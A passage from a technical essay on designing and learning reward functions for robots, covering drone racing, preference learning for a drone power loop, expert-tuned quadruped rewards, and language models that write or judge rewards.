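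The reward function could be this short because a racing team wants almost nothing but fast laps, and progress measures lap time well. Like the repaired bicycle reward, the progress term subtracts points for lost ground, so flying in circles earns nothing and each lap earns about the same total whatever path the drone takes. To earn more in an episode of 1,500 steps, the drone has to fly more laps. The designers did not have to describe a good racing line, and Swift found tighter turns than the champions flew.

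Ending the episode after a crash also makes the collision penalty easier to set. A drone that crashes loses 5 points plus everything it would have earned in the rest of the episode. That extra loss is small for an early policy that makes little progress, so the penalty does little to discourage further attempts, but it amounts to many gates' worth of progress for a fast policy. The effective penalty therefore grows as the policy improves, roughly as Knox and colleagues recommend, without anyone adjusting it. A drone could still hover in front of a gate and collect the camera term, so the designers had to give that term a modest weight.

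Ending the episode after a crash would not solve the problem for a car on a public road. The harm to other people matters more there than the car's lost progress, and there is no natural way to weigh their injuries against the passengers' time. On a race track, a crash mostly hurts the car's race result, which depends on time.

Swift's losses show how flying for the fastest lap can differ from flying to win. Of its ten defeats, four came from hitting a gate, four from hitting the opponent and two from being slower. The policy received no information about the other drone, and the crash term covered only gates and the edges of the flying area. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to reduce the risk of crashing. Swift always flew for the fastest expected time, so it may have taken too much risk when it was ahead and too little when it was behind. A reward for winning would need a different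 formula and the opponent's position in the state.

The gates were also fixed, and Swift had a map of them. Drone research has since turned to moving, unmapped obstacles. According to Xu and colleagues, the policy by Fan and colleagues can make fast evasive manoeuvres without a map, even when the drone and the obstacle approach each other at high speed.

### Judging a trade-off from clips

When no single measurement captures the goal, people can compare behaviours instead. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of short simulated drives. From the answers, their program inferred how to weight quantities such as speed, lane position and distance from other cars, so nobody had to set those weights by hand. Knox and colleagues note that methods like this have traditionally learned only the weights, so the designer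 still has to choose the quantities. A neural network can learn the quantities too.

Comparisons suit the parts of driving that are visible in a clip, such as whether a car passes a cyclist too closely or brakes too late. In Cao and colleagues' toy example, the designer wants the car to avoid obstacles at a safe speed while losing as little time as possible, which they say is difficult to specify directly.

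The size of the penalty for a crash is much harder to learn this way. Every sensible judge prefers a parked car to a crashed one and a successful trip to a parked car. These preferences rank the three outcomes but do not determine how many successful trips outweigh one crash. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of a gap from how consistently people choose, and here they would choose the same way almost every time. With the 10 percent allowance for mistakes that Christiano and colleagues used, the model predicts that people choose the better outcome with probability 0.944 if the gap is 5 points and 0.95 if it is 5,000. It is nearly impossible to tell these gaps apart from the labels, although the smaller penalty permits a thousand times as many crashes as the larger one.

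To decide how large the penalty should be, the judge would have to compare risks, such as 1,000 trips with one crash against 990 crash-free trips and ten cancelled ones. People can answer such a question in writing, but a clip of one or two seconds can't show the two options. A well-trained policy also crashes so rarely that the judge may never see a crash.

Knox and colleagues' test needs only the scores a reward gives the three drives, so it works on learned rewards as well as hand-written ones. They recommend such checks because they see no obvious way to evaluate a learned reward when the true one is unknown, and they consider blind trust in it unacceptable where safety is at stake.

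### Learning only what the simple reward leaves out

A designer who knows that collisions are bad and arrival is good need not make the judge teach both facts from nothing. Cao and colleagues add two rewards together:

learned reward = prior reward + residual

The prior reward is whatever the designer starts with, such as a rough formula, code written by a language model, or a reward inferred from demonstrations. It stays fixed, apart from some rescaling. The residual is a neural network that takes the robot's state, its action and the value of the prior reward, and outputs a correction between −1 and 1. Training fits the sum of the prior and the residual to the preference labels with the same Bradley–Terry formula as before. In the toy example, the prior would consist of the −1 and the 10, and the residual would add the preference for a safe speed and an efficient path.

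The experiments used two simulated walking robots and simulated robot arms that pressed buttons, opened doors and swept a puck into a hole. The labels were mostly synthetic. Cao and colleagues report that adding any of the three kinds of prior gave significantly better results than *PEBBLE*, which learns the whole reward from comparisons.

On two of the arm tasks, policies trained on the prior alone succeeded at most 60 percent of the time, and adding the residual raised this to 100 percent. In the button task, a reward inferred from demonstrations and then adjusted with comparisons gave 20 percent success, while the same reward with a residual gave 100 percent. Policies still succeeded when the prior's sign was reversed, because the residual learned to counteract it, though on one task they learned more slowly than with *PEBBLE*.

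The method also needed fewer labels and was less affected by wrong ones. When 10 percent of the labels in the button task were wrong, adding a hand-written prior to an established method raised its success rate from 16 to 99 percent. With 15 percent wrong, the prior raised it from 2 to 46 percent. Five volunteers also supplied 400 comparisons for a task in which the arm opens a window, and the policy with a prior again learned faster. Although the volunteers could see each clip's true score, most preferred the lower-scoring clip when the higher-scoring one looked clumsy.

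The researchers trained policies in simulation with synthetic labels and ran them on a real robot arm. On the hardest task, picking up a block and carrying it to a target, the policy with a prior succeeded in 95 percent of attempts after 800,000 training steps, while *PEBBLE* never succeeded. On the easier pushing task, the two ended at 95 and 90 percent, respectively.

None of these experiments tested avoidance, since no robot had an obstacle to steer around and nobody counted collisions. But two of the priors reproduced the problem of the parked car. For camera-guided robot arms, Cao and colleagues wrote a prior that subtracted 1 point whenever the hand left a corridor around the expected path. Policies trained on this penalty alone learned to stay in the corridor but almost never completed the task. The residual supplied the missing goal. For one of the walking robots, the language model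 GPT-5 wrote a reward that added separate terms for speed, posture and height, so a robot that stood still at the right height received half of the maximum reward. The residual had to cancel part of this reward before the robot could learn to walk.

In both cases the prior was too cautious and the residual had to get the robot moving. Correcting a collision penalty that is too small may be harder, because the residual can change the reward by only 1 point per step. In the toy example, it could raise the penalty for a one-step contact from 1 to 2, which is just enough to make the clean detour the better route, but not to 100 or 1,000. Even subtracting a point at every step of the short route would add up to only about 18 points after discounting. A designer who needs a large penalty would have to put it in the prior by hand, but this can shrink the other rewards, because Cao and colleagues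 divide the prior by its standard deviation whenever that exceeds 1. If a crash carries a penalty of 1,000 points and happens on one step in a hundred, the standard deviation is about 100, so the crash penalty shrinks to 10 points and the reward for reaching the goal to 0.1. The judge's corrections could then outweigh the goal reward but not the crash penalty.

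## A drone's powerloop learned from 1,000 comparisons

Merk and colleagues, at the University of Zurich, taught a drone the power loop from comparisons alone, without a hand-written prior like the one Cao and colleagues used. They also checked how often their own hand-written reward for the manoeuvre agreed with a human annotator. They posted the study, *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, in August 2025 and later revised it. The versions describe some results differently.

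### Thirty centimetres against 1.8 metres a second

The hand-written reward adds 0.5 points for each metre a second of speed along the target circle and subtracts 3 points for each metre of distance from the circle's plane. A drone that drifts 0.3 metres out of the plane loses 0.9 points, as many as it gains from 1.8 metres a second of speed. A perfectly flat loop at 4 metres a second therefore scores the same as a loop at 5.8 metres a second that stays 0.3 metres out of the plane, provided both speeds are below the cap. Nobody planning a power loop would specify that trade-off in advance, but a designer who picks these weights accepts it, possibly without knowing.

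Merk and colleagues penalised jerky commands to protect the hardware, and this penalty involves a similar trade-off. The formula takes the size of the high-frequency part of a command, adds the square of that size, and multiplies the sum by a weight, which is 0.008 for the turning rates. If the rates are in radians a second, a size of 1 lowers the reward by 0.016 points, as much as flying 5 millimetres out of the plane. A size of 10 lowers it by 0.88 points, as much as flying 29 centimetres out of the plane.

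The formula has no term for the shape of the loop within its plane. A drone that flies 20 degrees off the direction of the circle still gets 94 percent of the reward for its speed. At 5 metres a second it loses 0.15 points, the same as for drifting 5 centimetres out of the plane, although a viewer would probably notice the crooked path before the drift.

The formula doesn't reward turning upside down either. At the top of a circle of radius r, a drone flying at speed v has to accelerate downwards at v²/r. Gravity supplies up to 9.81 metres per second squared of this, so the drone needs to turn over and push itself down only if v is greater than √(9.81 × r). For a circle of radius 1.5 metres, that speed is 3.8 metres per second. If the designer had capped the rewarded speed at 3 metres per second, a drone could have earned the full reward by rocking as it flew round the circle, without turning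 upside down.

Merk and colleagues used this formula to train a policy directly, to produce synthetic preferences, and to grade the trained policies.

### From five networks to a probability

The study compares two ways of learning from labels. Preference PPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues did, and trains the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm closely related to TRPO. The new method, Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), also accounts for the reward model's uncertainty.

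As in *PEBBLE*, the drone first explores with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states before the judge starts comparing clips. REC's reward model is an ensemble of five neural networks, each of which scores every moment from the drone's observations and command. REC treats the reward at each moment as a draw from a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation of the five scores.

The judge compares whole clips, so the program has to combine the moments. It adds up the means to get a total m for the clip. To get the clip's spread s, it squares the spreads at all the moments, adds the squares and takes the square root. A clip lasts 1.25 seconds, or about 62 moments at fifty commands a second, so a spread of 0.05 at every moment gives the clip a spread of 0.05 × √62 ≈ 0.39. The probability that the judge prefers clip 1 is then

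P(1 preferred) = cdf[ (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ]

where cdf(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This is the probability that a random draw for clip 1 is higher than a random draw for clip 2.

Suppose one clip has a total of 3 and the other has 1. Bradley–Terry gives the better clip a probability of 0.88, regardless of the networks' spread. REC gives it a probability of 0.9998 if the spread is 0.05 at every moment, and 0.82 if the spread is 0.2. If the judge picks the worse clip, the cross-entropy loss is about 8.7 with the small spread and 1.7 with the large one. An unexpected choice therefore changes the reward model most where the five networks had agreed.

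The calculation assumes that errors at different moments are independent, which is doubtful, so REC probably understates the uncertainty for whole clips. A network that scores upside-down flight too highly will do so at every moment the drone is upside down. If each network's error stayed the same throughout a clip, the errors would not cancel. The clip's spread would be 62 × 0.05 = 3.1 instead of 0.39, and the probability in the example would fall from 0.9998 to 0.68.

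The networks may also become too alike, because they learn from the same labels. If their spread shrank to zero, the formula would give the higher-scoring clip a probability of 1, however small its lead. Merk and colleagues describe this as a return to Bradley–Terry, but Bradley–Terry would give a clip that leads by 0.1 points a probability of only 0.52. Merk and colleagues try to keep the networks from becoming too alike by adding a penalty to the reward model's training, equal to the squared difference between the average spread and a target of 0.05.

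The policy trains on the mean of the five networks' scores plus a bonus for uncertainty. At each step, the bonus is the absolute value of a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation equal to the spread of the scores. It averages about 0.8 times the spread, so the drone gets a larger bonus on average where the networks disagree more, and the judge then sees clips of that kind of flying. Because the bonus is not potential-based, a drone could collect it by tumbling in unfamiliar ways instead of flying a loop.

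Before each round of retraining, the program also tests the five networks on the newest labels, which none of them has trained on, and resets the worst one to random weights. This restores some variety and stops a poor network from distorting the mean.

Merk and colleagues give two different accounts of how the program picks pairs of clips. In the main text, a third of the pairs are random, a third are those on which the networks' predictions differ most, and a third match a recent clip with an older one. In their table of settings, half the pairs are random and half are chosen because the predictions differ.

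### Scores over three runs

Merk and colleagues tested both methods with 1,000 synthetic labels on the drone and on Walker, the simulated two-legged robot. They added REC's components to Preference PPO one at a time. Each score below is the highest reached during training, measured by the task's hand-written reward and averaged over three runs with different random seeds. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across the runs.

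| Method | Drone, power loop | Walker, walking |
|---|---|---|
| PPO trained on the hand-written reward | 432.4 ± 190.8 | 930.7 ± 12.0 |
| Preference PPO | 238.9 ± 157.5 | 719.0 ± 9.3 |
| Preference PPO with the bell-curve formula | 281.0 ± 187.4 | 777.5 ± 66.2 |
| The same with the uncertainty bonus | 153.9 ± 174.2 | 829.4 ± 55.5 |
| The same with resetting (complete REC) | 382.4 ± 80.8 | 815.1 ± 43.3 |

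On the drone, REC reached 88.4 percent of the score of the policy trained directly on the formula, and Preference PPO reached 55.2 percent.

Merk and colleagues write that on both tasks the bell-curve formula and the uncertainty bonus brought the largest gains, and that resetting mainly made the results more consistent. That fits the Walker results, but on the drone the bonus lowered the average from 281.0 to 153.9, below plain Preference PPO. Resetting then raised it by 228.5 points, more than any other change. One bad network may have kept the spread high and drawn the drone towards states that only that network scored highly, in which case resetting removed the cause. But the researchers added the components in only one order, so resetting might have worked just as well without the bonus.

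All of these differences are uncertain because each method had only three runs. REC leads Preference PPO on the drone by 143.5 points, with a standard error of about 102. The 127-point drop after adding the bonus has a standard error of about 148, so it could easily be chance. REC's 50-point shortfall against the policy trained on the formula is even less certain, with a standard error of about 120. In one version of the paper, the researchers acknowledge that the high variance prevented them from showing statistical significance across all conditions.

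Scores varied largely because many runs never got past a half flip. Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Drone Acrobatics (Extended Abstract)*, write that a loop needs extreme angular accelerations and that a tiny mistake can cause a crash, so a beginner has little room to improve gradually. A run either learns the full loop or gets stuck. Two runs that stopped at 50 points and one that reached 355 would have an average of 152 and a standard deviation of 176, almost exactly the figures for the method with the bonus but no resetting. Such an average mostly reflects how many of the three runs learned the loop.

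The policy trained on the hand-written reward had the largest spread, so comparisons are not the only cause of this difficulty. The reward seems to describe a loop well enough, but training on it doesn't reliably produce one. Merk and colleagues add that learning from preferences makes exploration harder, because no shaped reward guides the drone at the start.

### A score for copying the formula

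The experiment behind the 88.4 percent figure measured how much of a known formula the method could recover from 1,000 synthetic labels. The same formula produced the labels and graded the trained policy. No person took part, so the figure does not measure how people would judge the drone's flying.

This is a useful test of the learning method because the right answer is known. Preference PPO and REC had the same number of labels from the same source, so any real difference between them comes from how they used the labels. But the test cannot show that comparisons improve on the formula, because a policy that flew a more graceful loop at a lower speed would get a lower score even if a person preferred it.

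Synthetic labels also differ from human ones because the program works from the numbers, where it can detect a small drift out of the plane or a burst of jerky commands, while a person has to judge from an animation. The program records a tie only when the totals are equal. The drone study gives no score for the policy trained on human labels, and a score from the hand-written formula would be weak evidence of its quality, because the human judge often disagreed with that formula.

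### One thousand answers from one annotator

In the human experiment, the annotator compared pairs of clips shown as animations from the simulator, with all other settings unchanged. The annotator answered "I can't tell" for 64 of the 1,064 pairs shown, and the program replaced these to reach 1,000 labels. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes, an average of 16 seconds per pair. Christiano and colleagues' judge needed less than four seconds per comparison for the backflip, but that figure excludes training time. Merk and colleagues call the process time-consuming because the annotator had to watch two animations for every decision.

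The judge may have finished labeling well before training ended. The published settings list ten rounds of questions and 400,000 steps between rounds of retraining, which would put the last label at about four million of the thirty million steps. If so, the reward model was fixed for most of the policy's training, and Christiano and colleagues had found that policies can exploit gaps in a fixed reward model.

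Merk and colleagues then compared each of the annotator's answers with the choice that the hand-written reward would have made:

| | Annotator chose clip 1 | Annotator chose clip 2 | Annotator called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula scores clip 1 higher | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Formula scores clip 2 higher | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Without the 76 ties, 924 pairs remain. The annotator and the formula agreed on 323 + 238 = 561 of them, or 60.7 percent.

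Tossing a coin would give about 50 percent, so the raw figure makes the agreement look stronger than it is. Among the 924 pairs, the formula favoured clip 1 in 490 and the annotator chose it in 519. If their choices were unrelated, they would agree with probability

(490/924) × (519/924) + (434/924) × (405/924) ≈ 0.504

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that two judges achieve. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is

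(0.607 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) ≈ 0.21

which is low. The relationship is probably real, since sampling error on 924 pairs gives a range of about 58 to 64 percent, but it is weak. That range does not cover differences between judges, because only one person answered.

The table cannot show whether the annotator or the formula was wrong. One version of the paper calls the figure "a human accuracy of 60.7%", as if the formula were correct. The abstract of a later version cites the same number as evidence against hand-written rewards.

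### Reasons for the disagreement

Merk and colleagues argue that the low agreement reflects the limits of writing rewards by hand rather than poor labelling. They write that people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and visual impression, and that these qualities are hard to break down into Markovian reward terms. They also point out that the policy trained on the human labels flew the loop.

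Volunteers in Cao and colleagues' study often rejected higher-scoring clips that looked clumsy, which lends this argument some support. But the figure comes from a single annotator, so it may partly reflect that person's taste in loops.

The annotator and the formula disagreed on 39.3 percent of the pairs in the drone study, too many to plausibly explain by slips alone. If the formula matched the annotator's taste perfectly but the annotator answered some pairs at random, half the random answers would still agree with the formula by chance. The annotator would therefore have had to guess on 79 percent of the pairs to bring agreement down to 60.7 percent. By comparison, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) alters only 16 or 28 percent of its synthetic labels to make them resemble human ones.

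But even a careful judge may come close to guessing when two clips are nearly equal, and the program chose many of the pairs because its networks disagreed about them. If half the pairs were chosen this way and agreement on them was no better than chance, agreement on the rest would have been about 71 percent. If a third were chosen this way, it would have been 66 percent. The selection might therefore explain part of the gap, though pairs on which the networks disagree are not necessarily close according to the formula. The annotator called a tie or couldn't decide on 140 of the 1,064 pairs, which suggests that a fair number were hard to judge.

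The agreement rate also ignores how far apart the formula scores the two clips. A pair scored a tenth of a point apart counts as much as a pair scored fifty points apart. If most disagreements were on pairs with close scores, a policy trained on the formula might still fly a loop that the annotator liked, but many disagreements on pairs with widely different scores would mean the formula was seriously wrong.

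The short clips may also have caused disagreement. A loop with a radius of 1.5 metres takes 1.9 seconds at 5 metres a second, so a 1.25-second clip shows about two thirds of it. The formula's total covers only those 1.25 seconds, but a person can also see where the drone is heading. The formula can therefore give a higher total to a drone that flies fast along the circle but is about to lose control than to one that flies more slowly and safely, even though a sensible judge would prefer the slower one.

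*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares the usual assumption, that people choose between clips by the sum of rewards in each, with the idea that they choose by regret, which is how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) illustrates the difference with a task in which every step loses 1 point. Two clips both total −2, but one involves less regret, and readers are expected to prefer it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that regret fits a set of human preferences better, although summed reward is simpler to learn from. In a task without randomness, the two assumptions imply the same preference if both clips start in the same state and run to the end, but clips cut from the middle of a flight do not meet those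 conditions.

Part of the 39 percent may therefore come from adding up the reward over short clips rather than from a poor description of the loop. Learning from comparisons would have the same problem, because REC also assumes that the annotator chose by summed reward. If the annotator preferred a clip because of what was about to happen, REC would attribute the preference to the moments in the clip, much as Marklund and colleagues warned.

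The camera angle also affects what annotators can judge. The natural way to watch a loop is from the side, where its circle is visible, but from there a drone that drifts out of the loop's plane moves towards or away from the camera. If the camera is 10 metres from the loop, a drift of 0.3 metres changes the drone's apparent size by only about 3 percent, yet the formula deducts 0.9 points for it at every step. An annotator with this view would often disagree with the formula because the fault was almost invisible. Merk and colleagues accept that the angle affects how good a manoeuvre looks, and that annotators cannot directly see turning rates, thrust or energy use. In these cases, the formula may have correctly scored something the annotator would have cared about on the real drone.

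REC's reward model is also Markovian, because each network sees only the present observation and command. The observation includes the previous command, so the model can score an abrupt change between two steps, but it has no memory of the loop so far. If the authors are right that smoothness and timing cannot be expressed in Markovian terms, REC cannot learn them fully either. If the human labels did improve the loop, a Markovian formula could express the improvement, and a specialist might in principle have written that formula.

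Showing the annotator the same pairs twice would measure their consistency, and showing the pairs to other people would measure differences in taste. Merk and colleagues recommend using several annotators in future work. Until someone does this, the 60.7 percent figure is good evidence that one formula poorly predicted one annotator's choices between short clips, but weaker evidence about hand-written rewards in general.

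### Flights on the real drone

Merk and colleagues tested four policies on a real 220-gram drone without further training: the policy trained on the hand-written reward, the Preference PPO and REC policies trained on synthetic labels, and the REC policy trained on human labels. All four flew continuous power loops.

For the policies trained on synthetic labels, the researchers chose the saved version with the highest score. The flights therefore show that each method can produce a working loop, but not how often it does. Preference PPO averaged only 55.2 percent in simulation but still produced a policy good enough to fly, as did the hand-written formula, despite its disagreements with the annotator.

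When the labels came from a human, the annotator also chose which saved version to fly, since a designer who relies on preferences would have no formula to rank them. This gave the annotator influence beyond the 1,000 labels, because they could reject a version with a fault that the reward model had missed. It is a sensible safeguard, but it means the final flight doesn't test the learned reward on its own.

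The evidence from the real flights is a video and long-exposure photographs that show the drone's path as a line of light. They show that the drone completed the loops. Merk and colleagues do not report having outside viewers compare the human-trained policy with the one trained on the formula, so we can't tell from the study which flew the better loop.

They also used 1,000 human labels to train a drone to fly a vertical figure-8, which they call a double power loop. They wrote no reward function for it and left REC's settings unchanged. The power-loop formula rewards movement in one direction round a single circle, so a designer would have had to add a second circle and a rule for when to switch between the two. The judge only had to compare clips, and the resulting policy flew the manoeuvre on the real drone.

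A figure-8 is probably easier for a Markovian reward model than Hopper's double backflip. If the drone crosses the middle of the figure in two different directions, its velocity shows which loop comes next, so the model doesn't need information about the previous one. A specialist could probably have written a formula for this manoeuvre, so the experiment shows only that comparisons can replace writing one by hand.

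Merk and colleagues suggest that people without robotics expertise could specify new stunts this way, but they do not report a trial with such users. They also note that someone has to set up the camera view before the comparisons begin, which requires an idea of what the finished manoeuvre should look like.

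## A four-legged robot on stairs and obstacles: expert weights against a language model's judgments

A four-legged robot walking over rough ground needs a longer reward formula than a drone flying a power loop, because it has to keep to a given speed without falling, stumbling or wearing out the motors in its twelve joints. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to replace an expert-tuned reward of ten terms with a language model's judgments of which of two clips showed better walking. They used a simulated Unitree Go2, the same model of robot that Xu and colleagues had trained to dodge flying objects.

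### Ten terms for walking

The expert reward that Chen and colleagues used as their baseline adds up these terms at every step:

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | exp(−error² / 0.25), for the error in horizontal speed | 1.0 |
| Turning | exp(−error² / 0.25), for the error in turning speed | 0.5 |
| Vertical motion | square of the body's vertical speed | −2.0 |
| Rocking | squared speeds of roll and pitch | −0.05 |
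| Torque | squared torques of the joints | −0.00001 |
| Joint acceleration | squared accelerations of the joints | −0.00000025 |
| Collision | contact between a thigh or calf and anything else | −1.0 |
| Joint limits | a joint outside its permitted range | −10 |
| Air time | how long the feet stay in the air | 1.0 |
| Command change | squared change in the commands since the last step | −0.01 |

The speed and turning terms define the task. The penalties for vertical motion and rocking keep the body steady, which makes a fall less likely. The collision and air-time terms discourage stumbling by encouraging the robot to keep its shins off the edges and take long steps. The penalties on torque, joint acceleration and joint limits save energy and protect the motors, and the last term prevents jerky commands.

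Specialists do not agree on all the weights. *LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward for the same robot on flat ground, with the same ten terms plus one for body height. Nine of the ten shared weights are identical, but its torque penalty is twenty times as large. If all twelve joints exert 10 newton metres, the penalty subtracts 0.012 points per step with the smaller weight and 0.24 with the larger one.

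### Losing points for climbing

On flat ground, vertical motion means the robot is bouncing, but on stairs the robot has to rise. If each step is 17 centimetres high and 30 deep, and the robot keeps its body level, it rises 0.57 metres for every metre it moves forward. At a commanded speed of 1 metre a second, a robot that obeys exactly earns 1 point for speed and loses 2 × 0.57² ≈ 0.64 for vertical motion. Counting only these two terms, it does best by climbing at about 0.85 metres a second, which earns 0.45 points instead of 0.36. At a commanded speed of 2 metres a second, obeying earns 1 point and loses 2.57. Climbing more slowly also loses more than it earns, so the robot scores best by standing still at the foot of the stairs.

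Jian and colleagues used a separate reward for stairs. They nearly removed the penalty for vertical motion, cutting it from 2 to 0.00001, and raised the collision penalty from 1 to 5. They also added a penalty of 2 for stumbling, which is when a foot meets a strong sideways force while carrying almost no weight. Of the eleven weights in the reward for flat ground, only the one for turning stayed the same. Chen and colleagues report a single set of weights. If they used it on every terrain, their baseline was at a disadvantage on stairs and would have been easier to match there.

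The air-time term can also encourage the robot to keep a foot raised. In the code that Jian and colleagues published, the term applies only when a foot lands, and it equals the number of seconds the foot spent in the air minus 0.5. On flat ground, the robot loses 0.2 points when a foot lands after 0.3 seconds but loses nothing if the foot never lands. This may be why, in their instructions for stairs, they warn the language model against a robot that always keeps one foot off the ground.

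### How experts tune rewards

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, and 92 percent said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. To see how well this works, the researchers watched 30 people from American research universities, mostly doctoral students, design a reward for a much simpler task.

In this task, a simulated creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants had an hour to choose the numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings.

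Even so, 53 percent of them submitted a reward that did not describe the task correctly for every placement of the food and water. One participant assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and 1 to being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

When the food is nine steps from the water, a creature lucky enough to reach the food before it gets thirsty earns 2.7 points on the way. It then eats for about ten steps, earning 10 points, and loses 9 points on the way back, when it is both hungry and thirsty. The whole trip earns about 3.7 points in 28 steps, compared with 8.4 points for drinking the whole time.

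Booth and colleagues traced such mistakes mainly to how people chose the numbers. In the study, 83 percent of participants rated how good each state was on its own, and only 30 percent talked about how rewards add up over time. Almost all (97 percent) also shaped their reward, although the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward.

A reward function can also work well with one learning algorithm and fail with another. Booth and colleagues took 107 reward functions that participants had written at some point and trained policies on each with four algorithms. Over 5,000 practice episodes, one reward function led to a total true score of 232,055 with an algorithm called DDQN and 107 with another called A2C. The creature was therefore fed for about 46 of the 200 steps in an average episode with DDQN, and almost never with A2C. They had picked this example because the gap was large.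 When they repeated the test 30 times, the gap was smaller, with averages of about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C.

The rankings of the rewards are better evidence because they do not depend on one extreme case. Booth and colleagues ranked all 107 rewards by their results with each algorithm, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for the sixth, A2C and PPO.

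The participants' own choices showed the same problem. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one standard algorithm.

The study covered one small grid and gave people one hour. A specialist who has worked on walking robots for years will know more about the task, but must set ten weights instead of four numbers and cannot compute the best policy to check them.

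### Language models that write the reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the trial and error. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the source code of the simulator without its reward function. The search then ran as follows:

1. The language model writes 16 reward functions as computer code.
2. The program trains a policy on each one that runs, and measures how well the policy does the task.
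3. The language model receives the best reward function, with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.
4. The program repeats this until it has done five rounds.

One search can therefore involve training 80 policies, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task. The language model uses the record of the terms to decide what to change. For instance, if a penalty stays near zero throughout training, the model can raise the penalty's weight, rewrite its formula or replace it.

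Ma and colleagues tested the method on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including a four-legged one and a quadrotor. They report that the generated rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of the tasks. That figure seems to include ties, because it matches the 24 of 29 tasks on which the generated rewards did at least as well as the experts' (all nine in one set and 15 of 20 in the other).

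The comparison is biased in both directions. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards, but the search kept whichever formula scored best on the same measure later used to evaluate it.

Eureka does not automate the design of that measure. Step 2 needs a function F that scores a trained policy, and the search looks for the reward whose policy has the highest F. For the 20 tasks with two robot hands, F was 1 for success and 0 for failure. Eureka can turn such a sparse reward into a shaped one, but someone first has to define success. Nobody has an F for a graceful power loop, and with a poor substitute, the search would favor a reward whose policy scores well on the substitute but may not be graceful. The search also selects rewards by how well they work with one learning algorithm, so the results of Booth and colleagues suggest that these rewards would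 transfer badly to other algorithms.

Researchers have since tried to make the search more efficient and less dependent on F. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, wrote that good reward code often still took human intervention, many queries to the language model or repeated training. In their method, one component writes and checks the code, and another evaluates it and returns feedback. *ROOT* (2026) and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cite REvolve, which evolves reward code using human feedback, and RF-Agent, which organises the search as a tree.

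Human judges can partly replace F. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes sets of reward functions, people give feedback on videos of the results, and the model uses that feedback to refine the code. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025), a language model proposes settings for a four-legged robot's reward from an instruction in conversational language. A user ranks the resulting behaviours, and the program uses the ranking to find better settings. Starting from good candidates is meant to reduce the number of comparisons the user has to make.

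### Language models that judge clips

A language model can also replace the human judge in learning from preferences. Jian and colleagues described Christiano and colleagues' experiments to GPT-4o mini and asked it to act as the human judge. The model received each clip as a list of numbers rather than a video. The list covered 24 time steps and included the commanded and actual speeds, the height and tilt of the body, and which feet were touching the ground. The model answered five comparisons at a time.

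A transformer learned a reward from these answers, much as in the double-backflip experiment by Kim and colleagues, and the program kept collecting new labels as the robot improved. Because language models make mistakes, the training assumed that 15 percent of the labels were random. The language model was also instructed to decide which criteria mattered most at the current stage of training, so that before the robot could walk, the model could rank standing up above lying down.

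The learned reward did not replace the expert's. The robot trained on the sum

reward = expert reward + β × learned reward

with β set to 1 for most tasks and 50 for a backflip. The experiments therefore test whether a language model's judgments can improve on an expert reward, and they suggest that they can. A policy trained with both rewards climbed up and down a real staircase with steps 17 centimetres high. Policies trained for equally long on the expert reward alone, or on a reward from Eureka, often stumbled and fell. Since the combined reward also made learning faster, longer training might have narrowed the gap.

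The instructions could also change the robot's style. At 1.5 metres a second, the robot took 4.54 steps a second when told to take quick steps and 1.67 when told to take slow ones, compared with 2.78 under the expert reward alone. With the same requests, Eureka produced 3.06 and 2.38 steps a second. One full training run cost about $2.50 to $3 in language model fees.

Jian and colleagues also trained the robot to do a backflip. They first taught it to jump, started some attempts in mid-air and made the robot lighter during training, then restored its real weight for the test. The robot turned the full 360 degrees with the combined reward, but averaged 49 degrees with the hand-written reward alone and 53 with Eureka's. Their conclusion that hand-written rewards cannot achieve this is too broad, because the five-stage reward by Kim, Kwon and colleagues had already produced a backflip on a four-legged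 robot. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that result but object to the expert knowledge it required.

Their own instructions also required some expertise. For the backflip, they told the language model to prefer backward rotation, a high jump and little sideways tilt, which is close to the formula OpenAI wrote for Hopper. For walking, they wrote different instructions for each terrain. Those for stairs call for the robot to lift its feet higher, use all four of them and keep its body about 34 centimetres above the ground beneath it.

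### One judgment for each criterion

Chen and colleagues wanted to drop the expert reward from training altogether. They suspected that a language model judges poorly when it has to weigh speed against steadiness in a single answer, so they asked it three separate questions about each pair of clips:

- For velocity tracking, it had to say which robot kept closer to the commanded speed and rate of turning.
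- For stability, it had to say which robot kept its body at the right height, with less bouncing and rocking.
- For smoothness, it had to say which robot changed its commands less and stumbled less.

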